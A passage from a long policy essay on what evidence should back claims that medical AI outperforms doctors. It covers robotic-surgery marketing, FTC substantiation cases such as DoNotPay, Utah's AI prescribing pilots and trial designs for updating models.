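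To show that AI would do less harm than doctors, researchers need to count the mistakes of both in the same way. Doctors' mistakes matter to this comparison, though defenders of human supervision sometimes write as if care without AI were perfect. Emanuel told Southwick that nobody has a good measure of how often doctors misdiagnose patients, and that the comparison needs better data. The 12 million figure is an estimate, and no matching estimate exists for an AI system working alone.

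The two sides can test what doctors contribute without first agreeing on what it is. If an experienced doctor notices that a patient is frightened, can't afford the medicine or isn't going to take it, the benefit should show up in whether the patient gets better. A trial that counted only correct diagnoses would miss this benefit, but following patients for a year would capture much of it, even if no one could say exactly what the doctor had done.

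The positions are also somewhat closer than the headlines suggest. In *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), the AMA accepts that individual tasks will change as technology advances, and says that its aim is not to preserve every task doctors perform. But EMARKETER reports a survey in which 99% of doctors said that physicians should keep final authority. This shows how strongly doctors would resist autonomous AI, but it isn't evidence that patients are safer with doctors in charge.

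### Which claims have outcome evidence now

The claim that AI helps professionals has the best support. The evidence is strong that it helps them find breast cancers on mammograms and growths during colonoscopy, but neither result shows that fewer patients die. Among the tasks covered here, only reading heart tracings has evidence on deaths, and it comes from a single trial with a borderline result. In primary care, AI advice seems to reduce mistakes in the records, but nobody has shown that it makes patients healthier.

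Nearly all the evidence that AI outperforms professionals comes from written cases and conversations with actors. Insulin adjustment is an exception, but a narrow one, with only 32 patients. It is reasonable to say that the best systems diagnose difficult written cases more accurately than generalist doctors do, but claiming that patients would do better with AI than with a doctor goes well beyond the evidence.

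The claim that AI does better without professionals has the weakest evidence from real patients, because the main study supporting it can't establish whether the doctors read the AI's advice. The claim may still prove true for some tasks, perhaps soon. If it does, requiring a doctor to approve every decision would harm patients, so the question deserves a proper trial.

Such a trial could begin with a task where mistakes are easy to correct, such as renewing a prescription for a stable condition. Researchers would randomly assign patients to AI alone, a doctor alone or a doctor with the AI's advice, record whether the doctor opened the advice, and follow all the patients in the same way. Fortune reported in May 2026 that an AI system in Utah was already prescribing medicines without a physician involved, so the obstacles Emanuel describes can be overcome in some places. But the state's permission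 doesn't show that the system does the job better than a doctor, which would require comparing its patients with the other two groups.

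## Advertising claims and the law on proving them

Hospitals and companies rarely wait for such a trial before telling the public that a technology is better. Hospitals advertised surgical robots as superior before the first major randomised trials had reported, and sellers of AI systems now make similar claims. American law requires advertisers to have evidence for their claims, but it doesn't cover some of the people who make the boldest ones.

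### What hospital websites claimed about surgical robots

*Robotic Surgery Claims on United States Hospital Websites* (Jin, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2011) examined the websites of 400 randomly selected hospitals in June 2010. Of these hospitals, 164 (41%) described robotic surgery on their sites. The table shows what those sites contained.

| Content | Share of sites |
|---|---|
| A claim that robotic surgery is clinically superior | 86% |
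| Images or text supplied by the manufacturer | 73% |
| Robotic surgery on the homepage | 37% |
| A link to the manufacturer's website | 33% |
| A claim of better cancer control | 32% |
| A statement of what the robot was better than | 2% |
| Any mention of specific risks | 0% |

Only about three hospitals said what they were comparing against. The omission matters because a claim such as "less blood loss" may be true compared with open surgery but not with keyhole surgery. There was even less evidence for the promises of better cancer control. The Brisbane trial of prostate removal only began to enrol men that year.

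A later review covered 432 hospitals in six states, and over 44% of them promoted robotic gynaecological surgery online. Fierce Healthcare's *Hospitals oversell benefits of robotic surgery* reports that 92% of the sites promised a shorter recovery, 88% promised less pain and 76% promised less blood loss. According to MDedge, Schiavone and colleagues found that little of the content was based on high-quality data and that hospitals often overlooked the alternatives. A woman reading such a page could easily conclude that she needed robotic surgery to avoid a long cut, although ordinary keyhole surgery also avoids one.

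In Medical Xpress' *Hospitals misleading patients about benefits of robotic surgery, study suggests* (2011), Marty Makary, speaking for the 2011 study, said that people treat a hospital's website as medical information "in the voice of a physician". If so, they will be less sceptical of it than of an ordinary advertisement, even when the manufacturer wrote the text.

How much the marketing changed patients' choices is harder to show. Harvard Health's *Hospitals mislead patients about robotic surgery* notes that surgeons used robots for 15% of American prostate removals in 2004 and more than 80% in 2008, and takes this as a sign that the marketing worked. But surgeons' enthusiasm could explain much of the rise. Most of the switch had happened before the Brisbane trial enrolled anyone.

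These surveys are well over a decade old, and hospitals may have become more careful since then. *Direct-to-consumer internet promotion of robotic prostatectomy exhibits varying quality of information* (2012) suggested that the most practical remedy might be for the government and medical societies to promote their own balanced material.

### The FDA's 2019 warning and the 2025 clearance

In February 2019, the FDA warned patients and doctors about using surgical robots for mastectomy (breast removal) and other cancer operations (FDA, 2019). An official said the agency had not authorised robots for any cancer-related surgery, so nobody had established how survival compared with traditional surgery. The agency cited a report that survival may be lower after robotic surgery for cervical cancer, and a few reported injuries.

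Intuitive replied that surgeons and hospitals were confused about what the warning covered. Their confusion was understandable, because the FDA had already cleared robots for operations such as prostate removal, which surgeons usually perform to treat cancer. In *Caution with Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Mastectomy* (2021), the FDA focused on breast surgery and told researchers that any trial in that field must track recurrence and survival. RAPS's *FDA updates safety communication* reports that Intuitive said the update did not concern other operations.

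The FDA has since changed its position on mastectomy. On 15 December 2025 it cleared Intuitive's single-port robot, the da Vinci SP, for nipple-sparing mastectomy, which removes the breast tissue but leaves the nipple and most of the skin. In Innolitics' copy of the file, the clinical evidence came from a randomised trial, with short-term results for 26 women who had robotic surgery and 27 who had open surgery. The predicate was the same robot without mastectomy on its label, so Intuitive had no new technology to justify.

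Two months later, Noorchashm, Paasche-Orlow and Simon, three members of a campaign group called Harmed Americans for Reform in Medical-Device Safety, asked the FDA to withdraw the new use. Their *Citizen Petition* (2026) also asked the agency to restore the 2019 and 2021 warnings, which they say it removed in 2024 without explanation. They offer no evidence that the robotic operation controls cancer less well, but they argue, correctly, that nobody knows yet whether it does. In cervical cancer, short-term results had looked good before the later deaths appeared.

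The clearance also made the question harder to answer, because the trial stopped enrolling when the FDA granted it. Only 74 women had taken part. If cancer returned in 5% of women after open surgery and 10% after robotic surgery (invented rates), a trial would need about 430 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

For prostate cancer, by contrast, Intuitive says it used real-world data (records from ordinary practice) in its application for revised labelling on prostate removal, which the FDA cleared for two da Vinci models. Such records can cover many more years than a short trial, but they have the weaknesses of any observational study. The rules may soon change again. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, reported in September that the agency was also planning a workshop on robots that can act autonomously or at a distance.

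### How "not significant" became a "breakthrough"

The mastectomy trial also shows how a claim can become stronger as it reaches the public. The American Society of Breast Surgeons' *Robotic Reboot* (2026) contains both a press release and the researchers' abstract, so the first step, from abstract to press release, is easy to trace.

According to the abstract, women rated their satisfaction with their breasts before surgery and six months after. The average score fell by 0.6 points in the robotic group and by 6.3 points in the open group. If the two operations were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about 30% of the time. The researchers called this and two similar results favourable trends, and said that none was statistically significant.

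In the press release, Katherine Kopkash, the lead researcher, said that the robotic operations had "demonstrated improved patient satisfaction". But satisfaction had fallen in both groups, though less in one than in the other, possibly by chance. The release gives the correct result further down, but many readers will have stopped at the headline, which includes the phrase "Significant Potential Advantages".

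The trial's clearest finding was that removing the breast tissue took longer with the robot (142 minutes) than without it (84 minutes). Serious complications affected three women in the robotic group and eight in the open group. This is promising, but with 37 women in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 19% of the time. No woman's cancer had come back, but this is weak evidence of long-term safety because the trial was small and followed the women for less than three years.

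Local news made stronger claims. *Moraga mom is first in U.S. to undergo breakthrough robotic breast cancer surgery* (Bailey, 2026) called a Californian operation the first of its kind in the country, although the trial's surgeons had already used the robot on 37 women. In October, *New robotic nipple-saving technology offers hope for breast cancer survivors in Florida* (Capper, 2026) described an operation "designed to improve their quality of life". That is an intention, but a patient could easily take it for a result. By then the *Robotic Nipple-Sparing Mastectomy Adoption Tracker* (2026) listed 13 hospitals and practices, six of them with a confirmed operation.

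Claims about AI can grow in the same way. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy point out in *AI vs doctors* that Microsoft described its diagnostic system as "a complement to doctors", yet its study became the basis for claims that the technology is better than doctors.

### What American law requires of an advertiser

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal law against deceptive advertising. The FTC's policy on substantiation requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for a claim before they publish it.

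A reasonable basis means objective evidence, and the amount depends on the claim. The FTC advises businesses that they must have at least the evidence they claim to have in their ads, so a company that advertises a "clinically proven" product needs clinical proof. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the general standard as the evidence that experts in the field would consider adequate.

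The duty covers factual claims, whether the advertiser states or only implies them, about things that somebody could measure or check. Vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, needs no proof because reasonable customers don't take it as fact. Here is how the law would probably treat some invented advertisements for a medical AI system:

| Wording | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| "The future of medicine" | Puffery, so no proof needed |
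| "More accurate than a family doctor" | A factual claim that needs a comparison with family doctors |
| "Beat doctors in a clinical trial" | The company needs that trial, and the trial must support the claim |
| "Patients live longer with our AI" | A health claim, for which FTC staff would generally expect randomised trials |

The law relies on what experts consider adequate evidence, so its standard can be no stricter than theirs. If researchers came to accept a test against two doctors as proof about doctors in general, an advertiser could cite their opinion in its defence.

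The FTC asks for "competent and reliable scientific evidence" to support health claims. Hunton's *FTC Revises Longstanding Dietary Supplement Guide to Cover All Health Products* explains that the agency's 2022 guidance applies to diagnostic tests and health apps as well as supplements, and that its staff generally expect randomised trials in people. Kelley Drye's *Misguided*, written by lawyers who advise advertisers, objects that earlier policy treated such trials as the most reliable evidence but not the only acceptable kind, and that the agency is applying a standard meant for drugs to other products.

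The objection has some force for claims about accuracy. When an AI system and a group of doctors read the same scans, the comparison can be sound without randomising patients. The objection has much less force for claims that patients recover faster or live longer.

The company Xlear challenged the FTC's standard in court, but a federal judge in Utah dismissed the case as premature in 2026 (Gordon, Rothermel and colleagues, *Xlear Challenge to FTC Health Claims Substantiation Standard Dismissed*, 2026). The guidance therefore remains in place, but the court did not decide whether the FTC reads the law correctly.

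The law also leaves a large gap, because the FTC's authority mostly does not extend to non-profit organisations, which include most American hospitals. A manufacturer that advertised an unsupported claim would risk an FTC case, but a non-profit hospital that copied the claim onto its website would usually face less risk.

### The "robot lawyer" that nobody had tested against lawyers

The FTC has applied these rules to a claim that AI could replace a professional. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an AI chatbot that it promoted as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to The Verge, the company promised that AI would replace the entire $200 billion legal industry and claimed that its product could produce legal documents as expertly as a human lawyer.

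In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service worked at the level of a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality and accuracy of its legal features. The company agreed to settle, and the commissioners approved the final order 5-0 in January 2025. The order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023.

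The FTC (2025) says it charged DoNotPay with making "unsubstantiated claims" that its chatbot service operated like a lawyer. The FTC did not have to show that the chatbot was worse than a lawyer. A seller can break the law even if its claim later turns out to be true, because the offence is making the claim without evidence. The company, which knows the product best and profits from the claim, therefore bears the cost of testing.

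DoNotPay had claimed only to be an adequate substitute for a lawyer, which is a weaker claim than being better than one. The order bars it from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence. The FTC's summary of the settlement describes a broader ban on unsupported claims to substitute for any professional service. Since a company needs evidence to claim that its AI is as good as a professional, it also needs evidence for the stronger claim that its AI is better.

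The case is still a limited precedent. Because DoNotPay settled, no court ruled on how many lawyers a proper test would need, what kind they should be or which tasks they should do. The $193,000 payment was also small, enough to fund about 21 expert attempts at the $9,123 that each cost in the TasteVal study of AI research. The risk of such a payment may do little to deter a company that expects a bold claim to bring in millions of dollars.

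### The FTC's position in late 2026

Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that in December 2025 the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. This was the first result of the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which told the agency to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation.

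The Rytr case concerned what customers might do with the tool, while the DoNotPay case concerned what the seller said about its own product. When the FTC cancelled the Rytr order, it said it would still pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and it has continued to bring such cases. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over allegations that they had falsely claimed to offer an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening".

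The DoNotPay order still appears to be in force, though Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytrs Block* counted more reopened FTC orders in 2025 than in any earlier year and warned that "little should be considered safe". The reasoning in the DoNotPay case is less open to challenge than the reasoning in Rytr, because it applies to AI the same rule that covers advertising claims for vitamins and mattresses.

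In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, which could take the law in an odd direction. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports the FTC's warning that companies risk deceiving consumers if they alter a model's answers to comply with state laws such as Colorado's. Fentonmiller (2026), a critic of the proposal, summarises its theory in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*: companies market AI as helpful, so consumers expect the most accurate answers possible, and undisclosed steering deceives them. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the judge of what is true.

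Fentonmiller interprets the proposal to mean that even a word as vague as "helpful" implies a promise of accuracy. The FTC would then be strict about a claim that most people would call puffery, yet the proposal does nothing about a company that claims its model is better than a doctor without having tested it.

### A European rule on comparisons

The European Union's 2006 directive on misleading and comparative advertising requires advertisers who compare their product with a competitor's to do so objectively, on features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative. The directive does not mention AI. The rule applies only if the advertisement identifies a competitor, and it is unclear whether referring only to "doctors" does so.

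The word "representative" would still be a useful test for claims about AI. An accuracy score from 304 diagnostic puzzles is verifiable, but the puzzles don't represent the patients most doctors see. Carvalho and colleagues, based in Britain, want common standards for reporting studies of medical AI and want regulators to cover its marketing too.

### "Much better informed than any doctor in the country"

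Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, made this claim about AI second opinions at a summit in Washington on 29 September 2026. Littrell reports that he justified it by saying that a patient's record can run to a thousand pages, and that an AI system can read it but a doctor with six minutes for the visit can't.

This is a sensible argument for a narrower claim. A program can read more pages in six minutes than a person can, and it might find an old test result that the doctor would have missed. But it could read the whole record and still misjudge what matters in it. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers behind the o1 study, had doubts about how well the model would handle very long records.

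"Any doctor in the country" is also about the hardest comparison possible, because it includes the leading specialist in the patient's disease. No study has tested an AI system against such specialists across medicine. Kennedy could have cited several randomised trials if he had said that doctors often do better when they consult AI.

Others at the summit went further. Kennedy said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him that doctors now commit malpractice if they diagnose patients or prescribe drugs without consulting AI. Felipe Millon, who leads OpenAI's sales to government, told the audience much the same. In February, Richard Anderson, who runs a malpractice insurer, had described nearly the opposite risk. He said that if a doctor follows AI advice that departs from the standard of care and the patient is harmed, the doctor has by definition violated that standard. Anderson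 does expect AI to become the standard of care eventually, but bit by bit.

The American Medical Association and five specialty societies replied the next day, without naming anyone. They wrote that doctors evaluate patients in context, draw on years of training and take responsibility for the care they give. They also warned that claims like Kennedy's undermine patients' trust. In the passages Littrell quotes, they cited no study to support that warning or to show that doctors make better decisions than AI. Training and experience are reasons to expect good decisions, but they don't show how often doctors are right.

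Both sides have something to gain. The six groups represent people whose income and authority depend on the value of a doctor's judgement. OpenAI sells the product that its executives said doctors must consult. Both OpenAI and Anthropic helped to sponsor the summit. In the same week, according to Landi, the consultancy McKinsey claimed that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of American outpatient care, but "can perform" does not specify how well AI would do the work.

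Advertising law does not apply to what Kennedy said, because the FTC polices deception in commerce and a health secretary speaking about policy is not selling a product. American courts also protect political speech much more strongly than advertising, with good reason, since an agency that could punish officials and their critics for weak evidence would have great power over public debate. As a result, the official in charge of the nation's health policy can call a chatbot better than a doctor without the proof a company would need to say the same of its product.

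Millon's remark is a harder case, because he was speaking for a seller at an event the seller had helped to fund. Whether it counts as advertising would depend on the context. The case would be clearer if OpenAI quoted Kennedy's sentence in an advertisement, because advertisers generally need evidence for a claim even when they are quoting someone else. The company would then need a reasonable basis for comparing its product with every doctor in the country, and no published study provides one.

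## A graded standard: matching the claim to the evidence

American advertising law requires a company to have a reasonable basis for saying that its product is better than a doctor, but it leaves experts to decide how much evidence is enough. The amount should depend on the claim. Saying that an AI system scored higher than 20 doctors on a test requires far less evidence than saying that patients can do without their doctors.

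The tables below set out the minimum evidence that each of five claims should require. No regulator or journal has adopted this standard as a whole. It is based on what went right and wrong in tests of surgical robots, driverless cars and medical AI. An asterisk marks the parts that draw on existing frameworks. Each claim would also have to name the task, the cases, the people and the system version.

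| Claim about the AI | Comparator | Design | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored higher on a named test | Qualified people of the kind the claim mentions, with the same questions and stated tools* | Questions new to both sides, and a check for shortcuts | Score, with a confidence interval and the number of attempts* |
| More accurate on consecutive real cases | The professionals who normally handle those cases, with their usual tools | Every eligible case over a fixed period, at several sites* | Correct answers, as judged by people who don't know who gave them* |
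| Improves outcomes when professionals use it | Professionals working without it | Randomised trial* | A result that matters to patients, or a surrogate that reliably predicts it |
| Safe to act alone on a defined task | A limit on serious harm, fixed in advance and based on the professionals' own rate where anyone has measured it | Release in stages, with less supervision at each* | Serious harm per case, including harm to patients whom the system should have referred |
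| More reliable than professionals across a field | The professionals who normally handle each kind of case, including specialists | Randomised trials of AI alone against professionals, on a representative set of the field's tasks | Patients' results and serious failures on every major task |

| Claim about the AI | Harm record | Independence | What would withdraw the claim* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored higher on a named test | Dangerous wrong answers on both sides | Someone outside the company checks the questions and the grading | Leaked answers, a shortcut, or no lead on fresh questions |
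| More accurate on consecutive real cases | Missed dangerous conditions and false alarms on both sides | Hospitals and graders have no stake in the result | The lead disappears at other hospitals or in an important group of patients |
| Improves outcomes when professionals use it | Harms in both groups, with the same follow-up* | Researchers outside the company control the data and the analysis | A larger trial finds no benefit, or longer follow-up finds harm |
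| Safe to act alone on a defined task | A log of every use, and follow-up of a random sample | A regulator or auditor can see the records and stop the system | Harm above the limit, or an update beyond what the regulator agreed to* |
| More reliable than professionals across a field | Enough cases to compare rare harms, and continued monitoring* | Unconnected research groups reach the same result | A major task on which the AI is worse, or one fault that harms many patients at once |

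These claims don't run in order from weakest to strongest. An AI system might improve doctors' results but be unsafe to use on its own, or it might be safe on its own for a simple task but no better at it than a doctor.

Independent evaluation is needed even for test scores. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a dispute that began in June 2026, when Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone reported that three general-purpose models had outperformed two specialised medical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. After peer reviewers objected that the general models had trained on the answers to the test questions, the researchers added 100 questions based on physicians' real queries and asked doctors to rank the answers without knowing which system had written them. OpenEvidence still accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, while Oermann said they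 had made the required disclosures. A later study put OpenEvidence ahead, but the company had helped to collect the data and had paid the doctors who judged the answers. Each side can now cite a study in its favour, but neither study measured whether patients did better.

### Frameworks for reporting a study

The idea of stating in advance what result would lead developers to withdraw a claim comes from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It asks developers to give the exact model version, the uncertainty in its score, how they recruited the people in any human baseline, and what result would prove their conclusions wrong. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues think much of this would suit tests in other fields.

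Medicine has separate guidelines for different kinds of AI study. Suppose a company builds a system that detects strokes on brain scans and first measures its accuracy on scans that doctors have already diagnosed. STARD-AI (2025) covers studies like this. Researchers have to report where the scans came from, how they chose them, how they established the correct diagnoses and whether the system did worse for some groups of patients.

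Next, a few doctors try the system on real patients. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers these small early studies, which often show that a tool is confusing, slow or easy to ignore. Researchers following it report how they trained the users, how often users followed the advice, what errors occurred and whether anyone changed the software during the study. If the company then runs a randomised trial, CONSORT-AI (2020) adds items to the usual reporting guideline, including the version of the system, how staff dealt with poor-quality scans, and how the system's output affected decisions.

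None of these guidelines sets a pass mark. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that their own standard concerns the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A company could follow CONSORT-AI perfectly and report that its system made patients worse. The guidelines make it possible to check a claim, but someone still has to decide which claim the results support.

### Frameworks for introducing and updating a technology

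IDEAL, a framework for surgical innovation, sets out the order in which studies should happen and takes its name from the initials of its five stages. A surgeon tries a new operation on one or a few patients (idea), and a small team refines it (development). More surgeons then take it up while researchers measure their learning curves and agree on what the operation consists of (exploration). Researchers next compare it with the existing operation, usually in a randomised trial (assessment). After that, they use registries to look for rare or late harms (long-term monitoring).

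Marcus, Ramirez and Khan (2024) adapted this sequence to robots in *The IDEAL framework for surgical robotics*. They advise researchers who compare treatments to pay attention to learning curves, the setting and standardised outcomes. American hospitals largely skipped the assessment stage when they adopted the da Vinci robot for prostate removal.

IDEAL assumes that a technique stops changing before the main trial, and AI software may never do so. The FDA's predetermined change control plans partly deal with this. When a company applies to market an AI device, it can describe the updates it expects to make, how it will test each one and what the risks are. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those updates without a new application. For example, the maker of the stroke detector might plan to retrain it every three months and release a new version only if it still finds at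 least 92% of strokes in a fixed set of scans. Using it on children would probably fall outside the plan and need a new application. Such a plan can stop a device from getting worse, but it doesn't show that the device was better than a radiologist to begin with.

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on treatments, has tried to combine early use with research. Under its 2025 early value assessment of robotic surgery on soft tissue, hospitals may use the robots it covers for three years while they collect data on patients' results and costs. NICE will then review the evidence again.

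This is a sensible compromise when a technology is promising and already in use. But if hospitals record only their robotic operations, or if surgeons choose which patients get the robot, three more years of data will allow no better comparison than the existing evidence does. Salem and colleagues found 26% lower odds of complications with robotic stomach cancer surgery but rated the certainty of that evidence very low. They used GRADE, a common system that starts non-randomised studies at "low" and marks them down further for problems such as bias. NICE could get much stronger evidence if hospitals about to buy robots agreed to receive them in random order.

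### Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne. Patients pay $4.99 a month, answer health questions and scan their faces from five angles. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not treat severe acne.

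Nolla needs to support the claim that its system is safe to act alone on a defined task. Supervision loosens in three stages. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then prescribes by itself, and a physician reviews each case afterwards, up to the 500th patient. After that, a physician checks only a sample of cases.

Accounts of the pilot differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes a weekly sample in the last stage, but ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company as promising a 10% sample each month, and two physicians for every case in the first stage. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* says the second stage would add about 500 patients, bringing the total to 600. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events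 and written approval from the state.

Suppose there are no serious errors at all. The zero-failure bound, roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, gives the highest error rate that would still be compatible with that record:

| Stage | Cases without a serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve first | 100 | 3% |
| A physician reviews every case afterwards | 400 | 0.75% |
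| The first two stages together | 500 | 0.6% |
| A physician checks a sample (invented total of 5,000 patients) | 500 checked | 0.6% |

A system that made a serious error once in every 100 cases would have a 37% chance of getting through the first stage without one, and a system that made one in every 500 would have the same chance of getting through the first two stages. The first stage also can't show that the AI is safe on its own, because physicians can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. The useful figure from that stage is the number of prescriptions they stopped.

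The last stage adds less evidence than its size suggests. If there were ten serious errors among 5,000 patients, a random 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time. Physicians will also review every case in which the patient reports a side effect or the system refers the patient to a clinician. These reviews should catch many of the obvious harms, but not a skin cancer that both the patient and the AI misidentified as a pimple.

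Whether a bound of 0.6% is good enough depends on how often doctors make serious errors with the same treatments. Such errors are probably rare. If doctors seriously harm one acne patient in 10,000 (an invented rate), an AI system ten times as dangerous would still have about a 61% chance of seriously harming none of 500 patients. The pilot would be more informative if Utah had first set a maximum harm rate and then worked out how many patients each stage needed.

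### What agreement with physicians measures

Nolla's 95% target for agreement has similar limits. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. Physicians can also agree with a wrong prescription, especially if they see the AI's choice before making their own. The company says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, and that it tested over 10,000 cases beforehand. If the 96% came from those 10,000 cases, there could have been up to 400 disagreements, and one about a missed disease would matter far more than one about the strength of a cream.

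Whether a company passes can also depend on how it counts agreement. Since January, another company, Doctronic, has been testing an AI system in Utah that renews prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. Doctronic would meet a 95% target only by the second count. The reviewers were the company's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review.

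Nolla could learn more from its first stage if its two physicians each chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. Their rate of agreement would give Utah a professional baseline at almost no cost. If they agreed only 93% of the time, nobody could reasonably expect the AI to agree with either of them much more often.

Utah officials told the state's medical board that Doctronic must show consistent safety before it moves to the next phase (Utah Department of Commerce, *Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026). The department has since set a stricter test for a third company, Legion, whose AI also renews prescriptions. It requires over 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000. If none of those 1,250 requests led to a serious error, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be about 0.24%.

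Nolla's pilot is probably weakest on independence, because Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the team of physicians that oversees it. The state can send data to outside auditors, and Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state has contracted with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, among others, to test AI tools and report back. The pilot's results would be much more convincing if outside organizations like these reviewed a random sample of Nolla's cases.

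### Why the pilot cannot show that AI is better

Suppose that 70% of Nolla's patients have clearer skin after three months. This would not show that the AI did better than a doctor. The treatments work whoever prescribes them. Acne also comes and goes, and people tend to seek help when it is bad, so some would have improved anyway. And because the system doesn't take severe cases, its patients are easier to treat than a dermatologist's. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the improvement is due to the quality of the AI's decisions.

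A fair test would be feasible. Researchers could randomly assign patients to the AI or to an online doctor who can prescribe the same treatments. Dermatologists could then compare photographs taken before and after treatment, without knowing whether the AI or the doctor had prescribed it. If 70% of patients improved in both groups, a trial with about 330 people in each would have an 80% chance of showing that the AI was no more than ten percentage points worse. If the true rates were 80% with the AI and 70% with the doctor, about 290 in each would give the same chance of showing that the AI was better. Either trial would need about as many patients as Nolla will treat in its first two stages.

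A state can reasonably permit an AI system on weaker evidence than it would need to call that system superior, because permission can be narrow, temporary and easy to withdraw. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), for example, grants Nolla relief from certain rules for 12 months, states that this is not an endorsement and forbids the company to imply otherwise in its advertising. It also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. Utah's update on the earlier pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported that after about three months officials knew of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

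State permission also doesn't settle the federal questions. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in prescription renewals.

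Utah may soon replace these individual agreements with a general law. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a draft bill published on 24 November distinguishes three types of system. "Assistive" systems need a clinician's decision before anything happens. "Directive" systems act under an approved protocol before a clinician reviews the case. "Integrated autonomous" systems diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. A review is meaningful only if it covers the individual patient's case before the AI's output reaches the patient. Under these definitions, Nolla's system would probably pass through all three categories within a year, so it makes sense to require more evidence at each stage.

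### When waiting costs lives

The most serious objection to demanding trials is that patients may die while researchers run them. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die each year from not taking their medicines as prescribed, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. That would be about 37,500 deaths, but his examples include people who can't afford the medicine, and faster renewals won't help them. Doctronic also cites a survey, quoted by Medical Economics (2026), in which new patients in large American cities waited an average of about 26 days to see a doctor.

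The objection is right that an AI system should be compared with the care patients would otherwise get. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 people with a certain infection die without treatment, 30 die if an AI system treats them and 20 die if a good doctor does. In a district with no doctor, the health ministry should use the AI. It needs evidence that the system is better than no care, which is easier to get than evidence that it beats a doctor. But it would be false to say that the AI outperforms doctors, and if a district with enough doctors believed that claim and used the AI instead, 10 more of every 1,000 patients would die.

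Trials also need not delay the rollout. If the ministry can equip only 20 clinics a month, some patients have to wait anyway, so it can draw lots to decide which clinics go first and compare them with the rest. But if it could switch on the software everywhere at once, a trial would require holding some clinics back on purpose, which is justified only while it is uncertain whether the system helps.

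Researchers can also build a trial into ordinary care. In 2020, British hospitals in the RECOVERY trial randomly assigned Covid-19 patients to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several drugs, with very little extra paperwork. Within about three months, the researchers had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths within 28 days from 25.7% to 22.9%, and that hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were already prescribing, did not save lives. Skipping a trial in an emergency can also lose time, because doctors may give patients a treatment that doesn't work.

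### Models that change before a trial ends

By the time a five-year trial of an AI model ends, the model is usually no longer in use. This is a good reason not to demand long trials of every version. But some of the delay in getting evidence comes from funding choices. According to Dose of AI (2026), Anna Goldenberg and Jenna Wiens argued in *Nature Medicine* in April 2026 that funding tends to go to building new models rather than to the slower work of finding out whether they help patients.

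One solution is to test the service rather than a single version of the system. A hospital network could let the company update its system during the trial, under rules fixed in advance, and record which version handled each patient. The result would apply to the service with its updates, which is what the hospital is buying, but it would not show that any particular version was good.

A large network could also keep a small comparison group permanently. Suppose it treats 100,000 patients every three months and randomly assigns 10,000 of them to care without the AI. If about 2% of patients have a serious complication, the network could estimate the AI's effect to within about 0.3 percentage points each quarter, so it would soon notice an update that did substantial harm. But once the AI has clearly been saving lives for a year or two, it becomes wrong to keep withholding it from one patient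 in ten. The network could then compare each new version with the previous one instead.

### Professionals never passed such tests

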